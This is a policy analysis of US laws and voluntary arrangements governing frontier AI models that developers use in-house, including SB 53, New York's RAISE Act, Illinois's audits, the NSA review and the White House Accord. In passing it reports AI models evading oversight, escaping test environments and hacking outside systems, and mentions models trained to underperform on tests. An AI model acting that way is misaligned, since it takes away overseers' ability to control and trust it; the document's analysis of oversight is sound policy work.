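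## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have laws that give large developers duties for models that only their own staff use, whereas the EU AI Act addresses such models only in a recital. Most of these duties require developers to write documents and send them to a state office, and only Illinois requires an independent audit. Congress has passed no comparable law.

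### How California's law took shape

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 follows their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), he said the bill "does a little, not enough".

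The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Late amendments listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment replaced developers' duty to publish risk assessments of models they used in-house with a duty to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The reason given in the Act's closing findings is that releasing such documents could threaten public safety.

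The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 covers internal use because a model can create risks even when only employees use it. The Endowment also links one clause of the law to growing concern that advanced systems will evade the controls on them.

### Duties that wait for release and duties that do not

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. If Harrow, the imaginary developer, lets three banks use its model in their work, it has deployed the model even without a public launch, but letting an outside laboratory test the model is not deployment.

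A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Employees do not count as third parties, so letting them use a model is not deployment and never triggers this report.

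Other clauses apply to a large frontier developer whether or not it releases anything. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other subjects, the framework has to describe how the company

- reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

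The developer must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports in writing.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. It would not cover an in-house model that discriminated against job applicants, which would be a matter for employment law.

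Suppose Harrow had revenue of $600 million last year from earlier models. It finishes a model above the 10^26 threshold in January, uses it in-house for six months and sells access from July. Under SB 53, Harrow must already have a framework on its website in January and must follow its commitments on internal use. If it has made risk assessments, it sends summaries of them to OES around the end of March and the end of June. It publishes the transparency report in July. OES could therefore hear about risks from Harrow's internal models by spring, whereas the ministry in the earlier example, under a sales-only law, heard nothing until July. The public could read only the general framework until the launch.

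The framework is legally binding, but the developer largely decides its content, because SB 53 lists the subjects it must cover without setting a minimum safety standard for any of them. If Harrow promises to test a model's hacking abilities before engineers start using it and then skips the test, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. If Harrow's framework were vaguer, the Attorney General would have less to enforce.

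A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, since the category starts at $500 million. The EU can fine a model provider €15 million or more. Each violation of SB 53 can bring a separate penalty, but a company that earns billions could treat a few of them as a business expense.

### Which developers and models count

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. Later training counts towards the total. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 1.5 × 10^25 to tune it for in-house research, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

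The revenue test depends much more on sales. A company with wealthy investors could train a frontier model for its own use and sell nothing. Unless its affiliates had large revenues, it would not be a large frontier developer, so it would need neither a framework nor quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois use the same $500 million test. A company that keeps all its models in-house therefore falls largely outside these laws, although they do cover one that keeps only its best model in-house and earns enough from older ones.

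SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how far they rely on its output. A weekend trial by 20 researchers is presumably not extensive use, while running 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic reported doing, surely is. But if Harrow gives a single agent permission to rewrite the code that trains its next model, that use, though small by headcount and volume, could be more dangerous than having thousands of agents correct spelling in documentation.

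The word "extensively" appears in the text only in the clause on reviewing assessments before a decision to deploy or use a model. The clause on managing risk from internal use and the duty to send summaries both refer only to "internal use". Extensive use therefore has a narrower role than Kwon and Casper give it when they describe it as a threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. Harrow could argue that it had no need to review its assessments before a small trial, but it could not withhold a summary of a risk assessment just because few people had used the model.

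### New York's register

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

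The amendment replaced much of New York's RAISE Act with California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the original covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version adopts California's definition and its clauses on internal use.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than SB 53 in several respects. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's name, owners and addresses, and contacts for officials. Developers must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

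New York's register applies before release because the list of covered activities includes "develop". The state also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

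The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model sold to the public will almost certainly have users there, so this limit matters most for models used only inside a company. If Harrow trained its model in Texas and only its staff in Texas used it, the Act would not apply until an employee in New York logged in or Harrow launched the model and gained a customer in the state.

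### Illinois's audits

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It repeats California's clauses on internal use and adds a register, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and, from January 2028, a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit as the notable difference from the California and New York laws.

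The auditor must be competent to assess the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

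An audit covers the whole section of the Act that deals with frameworks and internal-use summaries. Harrow's auditor could check whether the company reviewed the risks before its engineers began using a model extensively, and whether it sent its summaries to the state. The auditor then writes and signs a report on compliance, any material departures and the company's internal controls. Harrow must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

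The audit tests whether Harrow complied with its own framework, so Harrow could pass by fully following a weak one. The state also relies heavily on the auditor, because the Act lets officials ask for the audit report but allows the developer to redact it to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Another clause protects unredacted reports held by the state from public requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some, though the Act does not explain how.

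The Illinois Act's registration and whistleblower protection rules apply from January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements apply a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no later date for the summaries on internal use, so they appear to start in 2027 as well. Illinois would then receive summaries for a year before it could enforce the framework behind them, though the same companies will already have frameworks for California. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a national standard because the leading developers operate across the country.

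California adopted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' models. SB 53, as passed, only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess risk.

The table compares the three states' frontier AI laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the Illinois penalties, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

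| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Trigger for registration | No register | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Same as New York |
| Trigger for the public report on a model | Supply to a third party | Supply to a third party | Supply to a third party |
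| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

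### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and a federal bill, and found three gaps in the rules on internal deployment. They finished the comparison before Illinois passed its law.

The first gap is unclear scope. A model that helps build its successor is both doing useful work and part of a research project, so a company can describe the activity as either. This matters a great deal in Europe, where the AI Act excludes some research. The state laws avoid much of the problem because they have no general exemption for a company's own research, though New York exempts academic research at universities. The main uncertainty in these laws is what "extensively" means.

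The second gap is that developers assess their models at fixed times, while in-house models keep changing. Suppose Harrow assesses its research model on 1 April and sends OES a summary on 30 June. In between, engineers change the model every day by training it on the company's private code, giving it new tools and letting it direct other models. Harrow's framework requires a new assessment whenever a change raises the model's score on a coding test by more than 5%. Each daily change raises the score by 0.5%, too little to require a new assessment.

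Each change raises the score by only 0.5%, well below the limit, but after 90 changes the score has risen by about 57%. Harrow has followed its framework, yet the summary that OES receives describes a version Harrow has since replaced. SB 53 allows this because the developer decides which changes are substantial. Under a better framework, Harrow would compare each version with the last one it assessed. The tenth day's version would then be 5.1% better, and Harrow would have to assess it. None of the three laws requires that comparison, although an Illinois auditor could recommend it if Harrow had departed from the Act in some material way.

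The third gap is that regulators lack information. Customers, researchers and journalists notice a public model's faults whether or not its developer reports them, but nobody outside the company uses an in-house model. To tell whether the law applies, a regulator may need to know how much computation a company used, and often only the company has that figure. Incident reports describe failures but not the months of ordinary use before them, and the quarterly summaries do not have to include the underlying test data.

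Employees may be the only other source of information. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed the protected group. An engineer outside this group who uses the model every day and sees it evade a control would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

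### What Kwon and Casper's account of New York leaves out

Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, when Hochul had signed the original Act but not the amendment. They cite an earlier version of the bill, but their description matches the amended text on most points. The Act requires frameworks that cover internal use, summaries every three months, incident reports within 72 hours and registration. As they say, it has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law protects some employees who report dangers or breaches of the law.

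Kwon and Casper conclude that the register identifies developers but not the models that developers use in-house. That is true of the details the Act lists. But the Act also requires disclosure statements to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429, which they do not mention, lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York could try to require a list of in-house frontier models, or the test results behind each summary, without new legislation.

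A developer might challenge such a rule. Section 1429 gives fairly modest examples, such as information after an incident and copies of frameworks, so a court might doubt that the legislature meant the office to collect raw test data. A rule requiring a list of models would be easier to defend. The office has the power, at least on paper, to narrow the third gap, but California's OES has no comparable power under SB 53.

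### Putting the laws into practice

Two studies appeared in autumn 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the choices California still has to make.

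The Carnegie study presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Because companies know most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government verifies their claims. Early decisions will matter for years, including those about which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and his colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure government learns enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for the full automation of AI research, which would happen largely inside developers.

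Their reading of SB 53 is more generous than that of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. On the text, the critics are right about internal use. OES receives summaries, but SB 53 does not let it inspect a model or demand the data behind a summary. "Trust but verify" describes what California could build better than what it has. (The Carnegie study's authors include one who has since joined OES and another who has joined Anthropic, so its ideas have a path into both places.)

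From January 2027, California's OES must publish a yearly report on critical incidents, with the details combined and made anonymous. From then on, the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". SB 53 does not require OES to publish anything about the summaries on internal use, even in combined form.

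### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which could require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights. No state law gives officials as much access. The programme would look for the dangers most often associated with in-house models, including scheming and loss of control.

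The bill's ban on deployment doesn't match that aim. Kwon and Casper explain that every developer of an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part in the programme, and could not deploy its model if it did not comply. But the bill defines deployment as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". If Harrow refused to cooperate, the ban would stop it from selling the model in July but would not stop its engineers from using it from January to June, or for years if Harrow never launched it.

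Harrow might still be breaking the duty to take part, depending on whether using a model for in-house research counts as use in commerce, which Kwon and Casper think is arguable. The department would also have to know about the model before it could ask for the weights. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic has drafted a federal law that would let a court halt a model's release or its use. The power to halt use would cover what the Hawley and Blumenthal bill leaves out, because a judge could order Harrow's engineers to stop in March. Harrow would also have a chance to contest the evidence in court, a chance Anthropic did not have before the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 took effect. But courts act only when somebody brings a case. Without a register of in-house models or inspectors who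 could find them, the government might not learn enough to ask for an order until after an incident.

A federal law could also weaken the existing rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress passed a law that overrode state laws and applied only when a model is released, developers could stop sending summaries on internal use.

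### The case for starting before release

Kwon and Casper's basic argument for earlier rules is that developers already test and secure the models they sell, and should take the same precautions with comparable models they keep in-house. In-house models may also shape the public models that follow them.

Competition strengthens the argument for a rule that binds competing companies alike. Protecting a valuable in-house model might mean isolating its computers from the internet, monitoring staff and vetting every supplier, all of which slows work down. Each company has a reason to postpone these measures, because the first to get a powerful research model running may keep extending its lead. A shared rule would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, although it might not cover developers in other countries.

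Opponents worry that if a law covers every in-house experiment, scientists will spend time on forms instead of research, and some useful experiments won't happen. The state laws do little harm of this kind because they don't require a permit to run an experiment. A stricter law would need a good way to separate experiments from real use. Kwon and Casper suggest considering whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger fairly closely, but regulators would have to take the company's word for most of them. The last criterion would also cover helpful-only models that safety researchers use for testing, so it would need an exception.

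Their alternative is to limit the total computation a company uses to run a model. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. A limit of 10^24 operations would let Harrow generate 500 billion tokens before it had to assess the model. Twenty researchers generating a million tokens each per day would take 68 years to reach that limit, while 30,000 agents each producing 50 tokens per second without a break would reach it in under four days. Small experiments would therefore stay under the limit and mass use would soon exceed it. An inspector could check use against computing records, but the limit would miss a single agent with access to the training code.

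Secrecy is a serious concern for companies, because a description of an in-house model could reveal years of expensive research, and a government office that collected such descriptions would attract spies. The states have responded by exempting sensitive reports from public records laws. New York's exemption mistakenly refers to reports on internal use under section 1421, when section 1422 requires the summaries. A court would probably treat this as a slip, but companies may want it corrected. Illinois's audits take another approach, with the auditor inspecting documents where they are kept. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have long handled confidential information. Secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing the details of an in-house model than against showing them to an inspector.

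The same reply only partly answers the objection about cost. Large frontier developers can afford to write frameworks and hire auditors, and smaller companies are exempt from the most demanding duties. Governments may find it harder to pay for the work. OES would need staff who could understand a developer's test results, and would have to compete with the developers to hire them. If it couldn't hire them, the better data would go unread. The pathogen rules are a warning here too, since they probably account for part of the later rise in the cost of anthrax research.

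Measurement is the hardest problem for any law that depends on test results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system and then to many agents working together. In-house research systems often consist of many such agents. Outside evaluators may also have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

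This is a good argument against making internal use depend on a passing test score. It is a weaker argument against reporting duties, because a developer can count the agents it runs, list what each can change, and record how often its monitors block an action without having a reliable test of deception. Anthropic has published figures like these for its main internal platform. None of the three state laws specifically requires developers to report them, but New York's office could consider asking for them.

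## Voluntary arrangements: company policies, pre-release review and the White House Accord

Developers published safety frameworks for about two years before California required them to. When developers consider a model dangerous, they usually decide for themselves which customers may have it. In 2026 the White House added two voluntary arrangements: a government review of some models shortly before release, and an accord in which six companies promised to control and audit their own work.

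### Who gets a restricted model

Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026), Anthropic had given the model to 50 organisations by the spring, which were using it to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic picked the partners and favoured organisations whose software many others depend on, since a repair by Microsoft protects everyone who runs Windows.

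When Anthropic planned to add another 70 organisations to the list, White House officials opposed the plan, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power. Their objection had no legal force of its own, and Anthropic had expanded the programme anyway by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

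Partners get access to the model for defensive work, and Anthropic expects them to share what they learn where they can. They use it online, so they never hold the weights, and a partner that broke the terms could lose its access. But it is harder to police what the model is used for than which accounts can use it. For example, a bank in the programme might scan its payment software, part of which came from a supplier. An attacker who had stolen the supplier's code would run much the same scan, and Anthropic might not be able to tell from the requests who owned the code.

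OpenAI restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had received. It began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. An earlier OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives some idea of the terms. It asked security professionals to verify their identity and still barred them from writing malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission.

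OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model's unrestricted abilities. It also depends more on the safeguards, because anyone who gets around the refusals gains abilities that OpenAI meant to keep for its testers. With Mythos Preview, that person would first need an account at a partner organisation.

Neither programme limits the developer's own staff.

### What companies promise about their own use

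A safety framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what the company will do when a model has them. The table compares how four companies' frameworks treat internal deployment. Anthropic's version dates from February 2026 and the others from 2025. OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework after the attack on Hugging Face. Meta issued an updated one in April 2026 that also covers loss of control.

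| | Threshold for in-house use | Required safeguard | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No single level; regular risk reports also cover in-house models | An explanation of the risks and the measures against them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of some risk reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | Safeguards during development, before any release | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted |
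| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Ability to speed up or automate AI research, once in-house use is large-scale | A review of the case that the risk is acceptable | Internal governance bodies | At the company's discretion |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | "High" or "critical" risk of enabling a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Access for a core research team only; at "critical", development stops | Senior leadership | Outside experts help with threat analysis and testing |

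Meta's 2025 policy set the most explicit limit on internal use, barring ordinary engineers from any model that reached the high-risk level. But Meta defined that level by how much a model could help with attacks and weapons, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre in those two areas could have been made available to everyone.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to addressing the particular danger of in-house models, because it covers whether a model can automate the research that produces its successors. It does not define "large-scale", just as California's law does not define "extensively". OpenAI's framework treats internal use mainly as a security problem until a model reaches the Critical level, as Astra did. At the level below, OpenAI must protect the model's weights and must add safeguards against misuse before release, but staff can use the model fairly freely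 in the meantime.

Companies can also go beyond their frameworks. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely, which it had not done with earlier models. A day is short, but most laws do not require a check before internal use.

A company can also suspend a model that its staff already use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one designed to work on long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI did not need an inspection or a court order to do this. A company that pauses a model voluntarily can also decide when the pause ends and how much to tell the public about it.

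In all four frameworks, the people who make the final decision also answer for the company's commercial success, and they can overrule an internal safety group even when its advice is good. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

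### Up to 30 days before release

The government was already testing some models before the executive order of June 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it.

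President Trump's order of 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence and for protecting the government's most sensitive systems. The order works in steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
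2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other permit for developing or releasing a model.

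Earlier drafts of the executive order had stronger terms. One would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump withdrew the May draft amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

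A developer can calculate how much computation it used but cannot look up a secret threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a published list of hacking tests would show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on the tests.

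### Why a model kept in-house falls outside the review

The order sets the timing of the review by counting back from the planned release to trusted partners. Several accounts describe it only as a review before public release, which comes later. Counting from the partner release means the timing also works for a model like Mythos Preview, which had partners but no public launch. Anthropic's staff began using that model on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. If the order had existed then and Anthropic had taken part, government testers could have had access from about 8 March, 12 days after internal use began.

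The longer a developer uses a model internally before release, the smaller the share of that period the review covers. Harrow, the imaginary developer, uses its model internally from January and supplies its first customer on 1 July. The government could have access from 1 June, after five months of internal use.

If Harrow never plans to release the model, there is no release date to count back from. The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development would be covered, but the answer leads only to access before a release and a joint choice of partners. Harrow has planned no release and wants no partners. It could still give the NSA access, but the order gives it no reason to.

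The benchmarks measure only cyber ability, so they would also leave out a system that could run most of a company's AI research but was mediocre at hacking, even if the company intended to release it.

Taking part is legally voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declines may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or wants to become a trusted partner. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had already been in such a conflict, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department restricted two of its models under export law, which developers would find hard to ignore when deciding whether to volunteer.

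### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework for this review. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

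Officials went over the framework with industry the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. Only participants would learn the details. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

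Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies were involved. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy too. Small labs have a practical reason to object, because larger competitors that have read the framework can plan their releases around it.

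The argument for hiding the benchmarks does not justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish how developers apply, how it protects their secrets and how it picks partners without revealing any tests. Publication would also let outsiders check whether the framework goes beyond the order to cover models in internal use. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* reports that, judging by leaks to the press, the framework does not address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

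In the meantime, companies continued to cooperate with the government on models intended for customers. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a summer in which several developers' models had broken out of their test environments. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

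- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
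- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Under the Accord, the company must monitor its models "during training and deployment", so the Accord applies much earlier in a model's life than the June order. If Harrow had signed, its promise would have applied while the model was still in training, before engineers started using it in January, and even if Harrow never sold anything.

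It is unclear whether the Accord covers internal use after training, because the quoted commitments do not define "deployment". If the word has its ordinary meaning of putting a model to work, Harrow's engineers are deploying the model from January. California's SB 53 uses the word only for supply to third parties, and a company that borrowed that definition could argue that the Accord does not cover the months between training and external release. That reading would defeat much of the Accord's purpose, since most of the summer's escapes happened inside developers.

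The Accord is weaker on enforcement. It sets no penalty, names no supervising agency and creates no certification system, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". If Harrow skipped its audit, the government could not fine it for breaking the Accord.

Even a completed audit might reveal little. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. As with Illinois's audits, a company could pass with controls that work as designed but are too weak. Illinois at least requires the developer to publish a summary, whereas under the Accord the auditor's findings go to the company's own board.

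The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to agree on dates. SpaceX attended on behalf of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of the result.

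| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to judge whether the companies will keep to them. The order is slightly odd, since each company hires its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. A fairly independent auditor might use that month to argue for better standards. The schedule is at least specific enough that a journalist could ask each company in January whom it hired.

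The task force, the Super Intelligence Force, dates from 4 October and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued developers over an alleged agreement to slow the pace of AI development. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot protect such meetings from antitrust claims as a statute could.

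Existing law might still give the promises some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those about customers' privacy, as deception. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit would be taking a legal risk, although one that quietly did less than the Accord asked might not be.

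### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the Accord, Amodei had made a more intrusive proposal, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not other companies did. He also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

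An evaluator inside Harrow could notice in February that engineers had given a helpful-only model access to the code that trains its successor, and object that week. An auditor who visited once a year might read about it in a log, if someone had kept one. Working inside the company also helps when models change every few days, because the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a report about an outdated version.

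Such access still depends on the company, as METR found at Anthropic, which could redact METR's study. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the company. Amodei's and Altman's pledges do not give evaluators the legal right to be on site that nuclear inspectors have, so the company can end the arrangement.

### When a company changes its promise

One argument for voluntary terms is that companies can adopt them quickly. The six companies signed the Accord within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, whereas New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. Anthropic could add a 24-hour hold for Mythos Preview without waiting for a change in the law. Developers also know more than officials about how their systems work, and National Law Review argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could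 quickly become obsolete.

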